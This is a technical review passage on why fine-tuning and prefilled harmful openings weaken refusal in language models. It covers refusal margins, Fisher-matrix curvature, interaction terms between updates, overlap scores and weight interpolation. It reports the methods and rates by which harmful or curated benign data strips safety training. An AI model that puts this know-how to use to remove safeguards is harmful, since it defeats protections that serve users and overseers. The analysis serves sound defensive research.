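Peng and colleagues found sharp drops in the refusal rate along lines in weight space, but the logits may still change smoothly there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that apparent jumps in ability can arise this way, because a test with a threshold can go from 0 to 1 while the score behind it rises smoothly. Thresholds do not explain every jump, however, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs.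 To tell which kind of jump lies behind a given loss of refusal, researchers have to measure the margins.

When updates shift all margins equally, the average change in margin predicts the direction of the change in refusal rate and the ranking of the updates, apart from ties where the curve is flat, but not the size of the change. When the shifts are unequal, the predicted ranking can be wrong too. Suppose ten prompts each have a margin of 6. One update lowers a single margin by 20, an average of 2 across the ten prompts, and raises harmful compliance to 10%. Another lowers every margin by 5 and leaves compliance at zero. Ranking the updates by average change in margin would wrongly predict that the second raises compliance more.

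Changes in refusal rate can also add exactly if no prompt is affected by both updates. For example, if one update weakens refusal only on requests about weapons and another only on requests about fraud, applying both changes the rate by the sum of their separate effects. How much two updates interact therefore depends on whether they lower margins on the same prompts, which we can't tell from an average rate.

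### The first few tokens of the answer

Real models can refuse in many ways, so researchers have to choose how to define the margin. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight opening tokens for refusal, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight for compliance, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". It combines the logits in each set with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The refusal value minus the compliance value is the log-odds of starting with a refusal token rather than a compliance token. With several tokens in a set, this difference is no longer exactly linear in the logits. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts the log-probability of a complete helpful answer from that of a complete refusal.

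The first token alone is a convenient measure of refusal, and for some models an informative one. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless ones, "Here", averaged 0.26. But "I" can also start a helpful answer. In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) lists token by token, "sorry" was the third token and "cannot" or "can't" was the seventh. Scoring a longer opening is more specific but misses refusals worded differently. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't", which covers about 88% of refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This score ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. It is useful, but even if linear reasoning predicted the score exactly, it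 would still get some refusals wrong.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, which would help explain why the opening predicts the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the paper's 330 harmful requests. The base model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. Starting the chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer led to harmful output 42.1% of the time.

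Fine-tuning can reverse those openings very quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured harmful compliance along the way. The log-odds below are a conversion of their rates:

| Gradient steps | Harmful compliance | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 2 | 22.4% | −1.2 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 2.0 |

Over successive pairs of steps, the rate rises by 21, 54 and 12 points, and the log-odds rise by 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8. Linearly extrapolating the rate from the first two steps predicts 43% after four steps and 64% after six. Extrapolating the log-odds instead predicts 85% and 99%. The log-odds predictions are closer both times but too high, perhaps because the loss gradient shrinks as the model learns the examples. This is only an illustration, since it uses one training run and the log-odds of a pooled rate are not the average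 margin.

The gradients and the changes in output were largest at the first few tokens. To test whether those changes caused the loss of safety, the researchers altered the training loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the aligned model's. After training on harmful examples, harmful compliance was then 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. After training on a benign dataset of dialogue summaries, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and summary quality improved almost as much.

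*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training acts mostly on the opening of a refusal because later tokens contribute little to the gradient. Once a refusal is under way, the text so far nearly determines what follows. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made models suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 as standard preference training did. For such models, a margin measured at the opening would leave out more of what keeps them safe.

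In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed logits directly. They found 50 tokens that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made more probable than its base model did when answering harmful requests. Adding 5 to those tokens' logits at every step cut the base model's harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while adding 5 to random tokens' logits left it at 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens raised compliance only to 41.5%. The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it looks, because most random tokens are so unlikely that adding 5 to their logits rarely makes the model choose them. The 50 also include common tokens such as a comma and "or", and a model pushed to overuse them might produce text too garbled to be harmful.

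### A first-order theory of the safety rate

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the argument from one opening token to whole answers. Their alignment score is the probability that the model produces an acceptable answer to a random prompt:

S(θ) = Eₓ Σ π_θ(y | x), summing over the answers y that are safe for x.

If the prompts are harmful requests and the model samples its answers, S is one minus the harmful compliance rate.

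Let R be the probability that the model reaches a given prefix, the part of an answer written so far. Let π(i) be the probability that the next token is i, and s(i) the probability that the finished answer is safe if token i comes next. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so when those change slightly, the change in S is, to first order, the sum of the effects of changing each one. This prefix contributes R Σᵢ s(i) Δπ(i) to that sum.

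A change Δz in the logits changes the probabilities by Δπ(i) ≈ π(i)(Δzᵢ − Σⱼ π(j)Δzⱼ), so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. Now let π⁺ be the probability of a safe ending from this prefix and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺. Let u⁺ be the distribution of the next token among answers that end safely, and u⁻ the same for answers that don't. Bayes' rule gives π(i)s(i) = π⁺u⁺(i), and putting this in turns the contribution into R π⁺(u⁺ − π)·Δz. Since π = π⁺u⁺ + π⁻u⁻, the difference u⁺ − π equals π⁻(u⁺ − u⁻), and so

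ΔS ≈ Eₓ Σ R · π⁺π⁻ · (u⁺ − u⁻)·Δz,

where the sum runs over all prefixes.

Because of the factor R, what a model would do after an opening it never uses has no effect on S. Superposition can fail for this reason too. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 2% of the time and turns back to a refusal in half of those cases, so its harmful compliance rate is 1%. One update raises the rate of harmful openings to 50%, which raises harmful compliance to 25%. Another update, applied alone, stops the model from turning back, which raises harmful compliance to 2%. Adding the two increases to the original 1% predicts 26%, but applying both updates gives 50%.

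The factor π⁺π⁻ is the slope p(1 − p) from the one-prompt example. It is at most 1/4, and it is close to zero when the model is almost certain to be safe or unsafe. So for a well-aligned model, the theory predicts almost no first-order change in S, whatever the update. Most of a large fall in safety must then come from the higher-order terms that the formula drops, so applying the formula once at the aligned weights can't predict such a fall, though it can describe a single small step from any point.

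The last factor is the projection of the logit change onto the direction that separates safe continuations from unsafe ones. It is zero if every logit rises equally, or if only the logit for "I" rises and "I" is equally likely to come next in safe and unsafe answers. If there is only one refusal token and one compliance token, the projection is the change in the refusal margin.

Huang and colleagues connect their formula to the importance of early tokens by pointing out that shorter prefixes have larger R, but the factor π⁺π⁻ explains that importance better. As an answer unfolds, its outcome becomes more settled on average, so the average of π⁺π⁻ can only shrink or stay the same. The larger R can't be the whole reason, because at any given position the values of R for all possible prefixes sum to one.

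### The stable-kernel assumption

To get from training data to Δz, the theory borrows from Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They adapt the one-step kernel formula to log-probabilities:

Δ log π(· | x) ≈ −η A K G.

K is the neural tangent kernel, G is the model's prediction minus the training target (the counterpart of χ), and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) has since applied this formula to the first token of refusals, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

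To explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that a training example's relative influence on different inputs stays roughly stable. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a lot, but the ranking of how strongly digits influenced one another was fairly stable after the early epochs. This supports predictions about the ranking of influences more than predictions about their size.

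Their evidence for language models is less direct. Computing K would have taken too much compute, so they used changes in the outputs to infer a lower bound on its size and the average sign of its effects. The lower bound can stay steady even when K's size changes. The models, from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, had at most 2.8 billion weights, and the experiments tracked the probabilities of various answers rather than refusal rates.

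An early effect can reverse even if the kernel is stable. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on preferred answers, rephrasings of those answers first became slightly more likely and then less likely, so a forecast from the first few steps would get the final direction wrong. In their account, learning an answer raises the probability of similar answers, but this effect weakens as the model's error on the training answer shrinks, and the training answer's growing probability leaves less for other answers.

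"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" describes a "squeezing effect" in training that lowers the probability of unwanted answers. If an unwanted answer is already unlikely, pushing it down further moves probability mainly to whichever answer was already most likely, and even the answer that training is meant to encourage can become less likely. Training against harmful answers could therefore strengthen a stock refusal, or some other response that was already likely, even if no training example rewards it.

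### Driving and rebound

In ordinary fine-tuning, G is π − t, where t is the target distribution in the training data. Huang and colleagues put this into their formula and separate the part that contains t from the part that contains π. For a one-token answer, with K set to the identity matrix so that no token's training affects another's logit, the result is

ΔS ≈ η π⁺π⁻ [(u⁺ − u⁻)·t − π⁺ Σᵢ u⁺(i)² + π⁻ Σᵢ u⁻(i)²].

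The term with t is the "driving force". It is positive if the training data look more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The other two terms make up the "rebound force", which depends only on the current model. It tends to lower S when the model is mostly safe and raise it when the model is mostly unsafe, and it is stronger when the answers are less varied. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound force is −0.89 if the model has one way to refuse, and −0.08 if it has ten equally likely ways.

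The rebound occurs because a gradient step lowers the probability of what the model currently predicts while raising that of the target. The formula contains no record of the model's original state, so the rebound is not a spring-like pull back to that state, despite the name. The change in S depends only on the sum of the two terms. If the training data match the model's own predictions exactly, G is zero and the terms cancel.

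### The staged fine-tuning experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, with three random seeds per setting. They left Qwen out of the safety-rate tests because its released version already had safety training. After a warm-up on Alpaca, they trained the models toward one behaviour and then toward its opposite, on 8,192 examples per stage. For safety, the first stage used safe answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, and the second used unsafe answers. They also trained models on bad advice and then good advice, and on film reviews of opposite sentiment.

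In all three settings, the second stage quickly undid the first, however long the first had lasted. The paper reports that broadly harmful behaviour learned from bad advice disappeared after "only a few SFT steps" (supervised fine-tuning steps) on good advice. It plots these reversals but does not estimate their rates or compare them with predictions from the formula.

A second experiment varied how uniform the safe answers were, from one fixed sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.") to ten different styles. The models started equally safe, but those trained on more uniform refusals lost safety faster when trained further on either harmful data or Alpaca, as the rebound term predicts. Huang and colleagues say that Alpaca isolates the rebound because it has little to do with safety. But the same kernel multiplies both terms, so if Alpaca barely affects the model's answers to harmful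 requests, the rebound should also be small. The training and the safety test also used the same harmful prompts, so the result may not carry over to new requests.

A third experiment reversed the first stage until the score returned to its starting value, within half a percentage point for safety, and then repeated the original training. Models relearned faster if their first stage had been longer. After the reversal, Gemma still gave the first-stage answers more probability than it had before the first stage. For BeaverTails with one seed, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 originally, −1.15 after reversing 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 after reversing 1,024. Two models can therefore have the same safety rate but respond differently to the same further training.

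These experiments test whether behaviour changes as the theory suggests, and Huang and colleagues call them "consistency evidence". They did not measure either force, because K and the distributions u⁺ and u⁻ are too large to compute for models of this size. They also did not apply two updates separately and then together, so the experiments do not test superposition.

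## Curvature and the interaction between two updates

Huang and colleagues' formula gives almost no first-order change in the safety rate of a well-aligned model, whatever the update. Similarly, any smooth safety measure that is at its best value at the aligned weights has zero slope there in every direction, since otherwise some small change to the weights would improve it. An update's effect on such a measure therefore starts with the second-order term, and the second-order term for two updates combined is not the sum of their separate terms.

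### The Fisher matrix

One measure is at its optimum by construction: how far the model's answers have moved from the aligned model's own. Let θ₀ be the aligned weights, π₀ the aligned model's probabilities and π the updated model's. The average KL divergence over a set of harmful requests x is

D(Δθ) = Eₓ Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)], summing over the answers y.

D is zero when there is no update, and it is never negative, so its slope at θ₀ must be zero. Its matrix of second derivatives there is the Fisher information matrix,

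F = E[∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ],

where the gradients are taken at θ₀ and the average is over requests and over answers that the aligned model itself would give. For small updates,

D(Δθ) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the curvature of D along v. It equals the average squared rate at which an answer's log-probability changes as the weights move along v. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. To second order, the contributions to D from moving along different eigenvectors add.

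This quadratic loss is the same for Δθ and −Δθ, so it can't predict whether an update makes the model more or less safe. An update that makes the model refuse more firmly can produce the same loss as one that makes it comply. Treating D as a loss of safety assumes that every departure from the aligned model makes the model less safe.

That assumption looks doubtful for some chat models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026) trained three of them further on safety preferences and added the resulting weight difference at increasing strength. The safety scores from a reward model kept rising for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so neither had started at an optimum for that measure. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already scored above 6, did not improve consistently.

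The quadratic formula can also get the size badly wrong. Take again the prompt with only two possible openings and a refusal margin of 6. The curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), or about 0.0025, and the estimates compare with the true divergence as follows:

| Fall in margin | Quadratic estimate of D | Actual D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.68 |

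The curvature is tiny at the aligned weights, where refusal is almost certain, and it grows as the margin falls. When the margin falls by 6, the formula's estimate is too low by a factor of 15.

### The interaction term

Suppose that the quadratic formula is accurate and we apply two updates, a and b, together. Multiplying out gives

½(a + b)ᵀF(a + b) = ½aᵀFa + ½bᵀFb + aᵀFb.

The first two terms are the contributions of each update on its own. The third is the interaction between them, which is positive when the updates push the model's answers in the same direction and negative when they push them in opposite directions.

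Along a single direction with curvature 100, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Two such moves in the same direction raise it by 2.0, whereas adding their separate effects predicts 1.0. If the second move reverses the first, the total change is zero. Scaling also fails, because half the move produces a quarter of the increase.

If two updates separately produce second-order changes of c₁ and c₂, the second-order change from applying both lies between (√c₁ − √c₂)² and (√c₁ + √c₂)². Two updates with equal changes can therefore produce up to four times the change of one, and ten can produce up to a hundred times. So a developer who checks ten fine-tunes separately and finds a small change each time could still see a large one after merging them all.

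Two updates at right angles can still interact. Take two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, and let a = (0.1, 0.1) and b = (0.1, −0.1). These updates are at right angles, and each has a second-order effect, ½xᵀFx, of 0.505. The combined update is (0.2, 0), which has an effect of 2.0, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, 1.01. The condition for no interaction is aᵀFb = 0, and checking it requires F as well as the updates.

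Two updates can have additive effects on the logits but not on the loss, so a large interaction in a safety loss does not prove that first-order predictions of the logits have failed.

The quadratic account also includes only pairwise interactions, so measuring three updates alone and in pairs would be enough to predict the effect of all three together. If the prediction failed, that would show that the updates had left the range where the formula works.

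### Why a random update should be harmless

A theory published in February 2026 uses the quadratic loss to explain why benign fine-tuning weakens safety. Its central assumption is called the Alignment Instability Condition. The theory starts from a baseline in which F has d sensitive directions and little curvature in any other direction, and fine-tuning moves the n weights in a random direction.

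If a model has n weights and d sensitive directions, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in those directions. With eight billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that share is about one part in 80 million. If each sensitive direction has curvature 100 and the rest have none, a random update of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0000006. An update of the same length entirely within the sensitive directions would raise it by 50.

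Benign fine-tuning damages refusal, so its updates can't be random in this sense. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning gradient overlaps from the first step with the sensitive directions. Movement along them then grows in proportion to training time t, and the quadratic loss grows as t². Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues analyse this kind of first-order overlap for a least-squares objective. They prove a lower bound on the unintended changes from fine-tuning that depends on how much the relevant gradient spaces overlap.

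The Alignment Instability Condition describes a less obvious mechanism, in which the first gradient does not point along the sensitive directions but the training path later bends into them.

### How the path bends

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ₀ and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Let P be the projection onto the d sensitive directions. The condition has three parts:

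1. The curvature of the safety loss is concentrated. Each of the top d eigenvalues of F is at least λ, and all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. The first gradient is nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

F^½ scales each direction by the square root of its curvature, so half the squared length of F^½v is the quadratic penalty for moving by v.

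To see where Hg comes from, treat training as a smooth path that always moves against the current gradient. The velocity at the start is −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. To second order in time,

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

If −g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first movement into them comes from ½t²Hg. This movement is proportional to t², so a loss that is quadratic in it increases in proportion to t⁴.

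Two weights are enough to show this. Let u and w both start at zero, with fine-tuning loss −u − uw, and let safety depend only on w, with curvature 100. At the start, changing w does nothing to the fine-tuning loss, so the gradient moves only u. Once u has grown, raising w lowers the loss as well. The path is u ≈ t and w ≈ t²/2, and the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴:

| Training time | Movement in w | Safety loss |
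|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the loss by 16. A forecast from the first gradient would give a loss of zero throughout, and a defence that projected the sensitive part out of only that gradient would remove nothing.

The forecast fails because it assumes the weights follow a straight path. Once the finished update, (0.4, 0.08), is known, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ gives 0.32 whatever path the weights took. The Alignment Instability Condition is mainly about predicting the update, which is a different problem from predicting behaviour from a known update.

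### When the fourth-power bound holds

The formal result bounds the movement into the sensitive directions from below, after weighting by curvature:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ₀)‖ ≥ ½γt² − ε√λ₁ t − Ct³.

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F, and C depends on λ₁ and on how smooth the fine-tuning loss is. The bound is useful only if training has lasted long enough for the t² term to exceed the small initial overlap, but not so long that the t³ error becomes as large as the t² term. If ε is large relative to γ, there may be no training length that meets both conditions.

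The result also assumes plain gradient descent with extremely small steps, not Adam on small batches. It further assumes that the aligned model's answers to safety prompts exactly match the ideal ones. The researchers offer a weaker version of this assumption, but it still requires the safety measure to have zero slope at θ₀.

From this, the researchers conclude that the safety loss is at least of order γ²t⁴, but their argument does not establish this bound early in training. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³, which is of order t³ early in training because the weights move a distance proportional to t. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could outweigh the bound. The toy example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. For a language model, whose safety loss is not exactly quadratic, the fourth-power law needs the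 further assumption that the cubic error is small.

The sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change. The researchers extend the proof to cover this, but the correction is another term of order t², so the bound holds only if the bending towards the sensitive directions outweighs the rotation.

The researchers call the damage "inevitable", which seems too strong for a result with so many conditions. A reworded abstract of the same framework appears in a June 2026 listing under the title of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026). In that version, the three conditions are "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and curvature "can" cause the drift. This wording better fits a theorem that starts from assumptions about g and H.

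Nobody has checked the fourth-power law itself. The theory's experiments tested whether F is concentrated in a few directions, and whether finished updates that overlap with those directions do more harm. They did not track safety loss during training, and they did not measure γ, because the required curvature takes too much compute to calculate for a language model.

### Is safety concentrated in a few directions?

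For the first test, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails. They treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting F fell steeply for every type of matrix.

Some of this apparent low rank is guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whatever the model is like. How steeply the eigenvalues fall within the first 100 is more informative, but interpreting it requires a comparison with something other than safety.

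In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison using 100 harmful requests, with refusals as the target answers, and 100 questions from SciQ, a science test. They looked at the 64 largest eigenvalues for each weight matrix. The largest made up 49% of the total for safety and 27% for science, and the top five made up 66% and 52%. Both were therefore concentrated, safety more so. The difference may come partly from the targets, since refusals tend to resemble one another more than answers to science questions do.

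Guo and colleagues also found that safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, which fits awkwardly with the picture of alignment as a region of sharp curvature. The two-opening example suggests that this happens because a model's probabilities respond less to a small change when it is more certain to refuse. If so, low curvature at the aligned weights is not evidence of robustness. Guo and colleagues report that the curvature also shifts within 100 examples of benign fine-tuning, so an F computed beforehand can soon be out of date.

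Estimating F from safe answers alone also leaves out rare harmful answers, which the true F includes because it averages over everything the model might answer. In the two-opening example with a margin of 6, the compliant opening has a probability of 0.25% but contributes more than 99% of the curvature, so an estimate from refusals alone would be about 400 times too small. With many possible answers, such an estimate might also miss directions that matter mainly for harmful ones.

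### The overlap score

The second test put the weight update from each fine-tuning run into the quadratic formula. For one weight matrix, the overlap score is

OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW)),

where vec(ΔW) is the update written out as one long list, and R is the same random projection that compressed the gradients. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the estimated safety loss from changing that matrix alone.

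The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Three datasets were benign: SamSum, which consists of dialogues to summarise, and random samples of 100 examples from Alpaca and GSM8K. Three contained no openly harmful requests, but earlier researchers had built or selected them to damage alignment. One of these, Alpaca Top 100, holds the Alpaca examples whose gradients best matched those of harmful data. The seventh, Pure Bad, pairs harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash then rated each model's answers to the AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

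| Dataset | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
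| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated harmful from benign for most of the datasets. The two bad-advice datasets had scores similar to Pure Bad, and the benign ones scored substantially lower. This supports using the Fisher matrix to rank updates, since the bad-advice data contains no requests for the kind of content that AdvBench tests.

The exception was Alpaca Top 100, which the score did not clearly separate from the benign data. Yet training on that dataset raised Llama's harmfulness rating to 3.70, slightly higher than bad medical advice did, while random Alpaca examples raised it to 1.76. The researchers suggest that noise from the random projection or the diversity of Alpaca could explain the failure.

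Projection noise is a plausible cause. Projecting to 4,096 dimensions typically changes the inner product of two vectors by about 1/64 of the product of their lengths. An error of that size could hide an update's small but damaging component along a very sensitive direction, which is the kind of component the theory is about.

Sorting datasets into groups is also easier than predicting how harmful each model will be. On Qwen with full fine-tuning, GSM8K produced a rating of 3.42, much closer to the 3.78 from risky financial advice than to the 2.15 from SamSum. A score that correctly puts GSM8K among the benign datasets would therefore understate how harmful the resulting model is.

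With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. The researchers think LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original F a poor guide, or that its restricted updates may make second-order bending more important. They tested neither idea, and the second can't fully explain the result, because the score uses the finished update, which already includes any bending.

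For the same reason, the score is less of a forecast than the researchers suggest. Its formula contains ΔW, so it can't be computed until the fine-tuning is done, although they say it needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed F. A developer therefore can't use it to decide whether to start the run. After the run, it can predict the result of a safety evaluation, which might avoid the need to generate and judge hundreds of answers.

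A further check would be whether the score predicts behaviour better than the length of the update alone, since a longer update in the same direction always scores higher. There is some reason to expect that it does, because *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that updates of similar length can have very different effects on a model's general abilities, though the paper is not about safety.

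The score also treats each weight matrix separately, so it omits every interaction term aᵀFb in which a is the change to one matrix and b the change to another. This assumes that the reductions in safety from changing different matrices add, and there is no reason to expect that in a stack of layers. The researchers also did not apply the score to two fine-tunes and their sum. Doing so would directly test the interaction term, because the score of the sum minus the two separate scores is 2aᵀFb, where a and b are now the weight updates from the two fine-tunes.

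### Does fine-tuning start at right angles to safety?

Some evidence fits a path that bends into sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. Harmful compliance still rose from at most 6% to between 53% and 55%. With random examples, it rose to between 63% and 83%. Direct overlap could also explain these results, because a gradient can have low similarity to one harmful gradient without being at right angles to the sensitive directions of F.

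Other evidence points to overlap from the beginning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on Alpaca and Dolly with LoRA and tracked how far the weights moved along "danger" directions, found by training the same models on harmful answers. The weights moved steadily further along these directions in all six runs. In the run they describe in most detail, Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the movement was fastest early on and then slowed. A path that started at right angles to the danger direction would have begun slowly and sped up. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) likewise proposes that fine-tuning undoes earlier behaviour along a persistent direction that early training establishes.

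In the Qwen run, the weights moved 6 units along the danger directions while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed, so the sudden loss of safety can't have come from the weights speeding up along those directions. It seems more likely that the same amount of movement did more damage once the model was further from its aligned weights. This isn't a clean test of the Alignment Instability Condition, because a danger direction need not be an eigenvector of F, and the runs used a variant of Adam.

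## Interpolation experiments between aligned and fine-tuned models

In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B run, the same amount of change in the weights seemed to do more damage when they were already further from the aligned model. A direct way to study this is to interpolate linearly between the weights of the aligned model and its fine-tuned version, and measure how often each intermediate model refuses. If the update's effect on refusal scales linearly, half the update should produce half the change in refusal rate.

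### Interpolation and the loss barrier

Interpolating between two models with weights θ_A and θ_B means computing

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B

for values of s between 0 and 1. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, this equals θ_A + sΔθ, so interpolating is the same as scaling the weight update. It requires no training, and every point on the line is a complete model that researchers can run and test.

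Most work of this kind tracks the loss. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compare the loss at each point with a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

B(s) = L(θ(s)) − [(1 − s)L(θ_A) + sL(θ_B)].

The loss barrier is the largest value of B(s). Two models are linearly mode connected if their losses are similar and the barrier is close to zero. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 2.5, the barrier is at least 2, and averaging their weights produces a much worse model than either.

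Networks trained from different random starts usually have a high barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that sharing the early part of training can remove it. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, list shared early training as one of two settings in which linear connectivity commonly appears. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found no barrier between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, interpret the absence of a barrier as a sign that pretraining guides later training into a flat region of the loss.

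The other setting is when researchers first match up the weights of the two networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders a network's weights without changing its function, so similar networks can have very different weights. Transformers have further symmetries, such as rotations of the vector that passes from layer to layer. After accounting for these, Theus and colleagues found lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models and between independently trained vision transformers. An aligned model and its fine-tuned version normally don't need this step, because fine-tuning starts from the aligned model's weights.

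### Low loss does not imply a linear response

A barrier of zero is a weaker condition than it sounds. B(s) is zero at both ends by definition, so a loss that sags far below the straight line still counts as having no barrier. A test of linearity has to count departures in both directions, and it has to use the output we care about. For an output f, such as the refusal margin on one prompt, the departure from the straight chord is

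C(s) = f(θ(s)) − [(1 − s)f(θ_A) + sf(θ_B)].

If C(s) is zero along the whole line, f changes in proportion to s and the first-order prediction from θ_A is exact. If f has constant curvature along the line, then

C(s) = −½s(1 − s) ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The departure is largest at the midpoint, where it is a quarter the size of the first-order prediction's error for the full update. In the toy network of two multiplied weights, moving both from 1 to 2 takes the output from 1 to 4. At the midpoint the output is 2.25, only 0.25 below the chord, but the first-order prediction for the full move is off by 1.

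As the weights are interpolated between two models, the outputs can depart from a straight line between the endpoint outputs while the loss stays low. Suppose the correct token's logit exceeds that of the only alternative by 4 in model A and by 10 in model B, which gives losses of 0.018 and 0.00005. Between A and B, this gap could rise to 9, fall to 6 and then rise to 10 without creating a loss barrier.

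The loss also depends on the dataset. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, construct large regions of weight space in which a small image network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly constant. Some of their weight changes affect only directions in the hidden layers along which no input in the dataset produces activation, though an input from outside the dataset could. A similar change to a language model might alter its response to a harmful request without affecting its answers to ordinary questions, though nobody has tested this with their method.

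Lanzillotta and Hofmann also split a network's response to a weight change into a first-order term, interactions between layers, and the effect of changing slopes in the activation functions. In networks trained on handwritten digits, with weight changes of 1% of each layer's size, interactions between layers dominated the nonlinear part throughout training. These interactions are the same kind of product that makes the toy network nonlinear.

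The loss along a line between two models can also start flat and then rise steeply. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained an image network on one task, then continued training either on a second task alone or on both tasks together. The first task's loss rose along the line from the starting weights to the model trained on the second task alone, but stayed low along the line to the model trained on both. With longer training, both lines left the starting weights almost at right angles to the 50 directions of highest curvature there, yet the loss still rose considerably along one of the lines. The two lines could not be distinguished by curvature at the starting weights, which is another reason to be wary of forecasts from a Fisher matrix computed only at the aligned weights.

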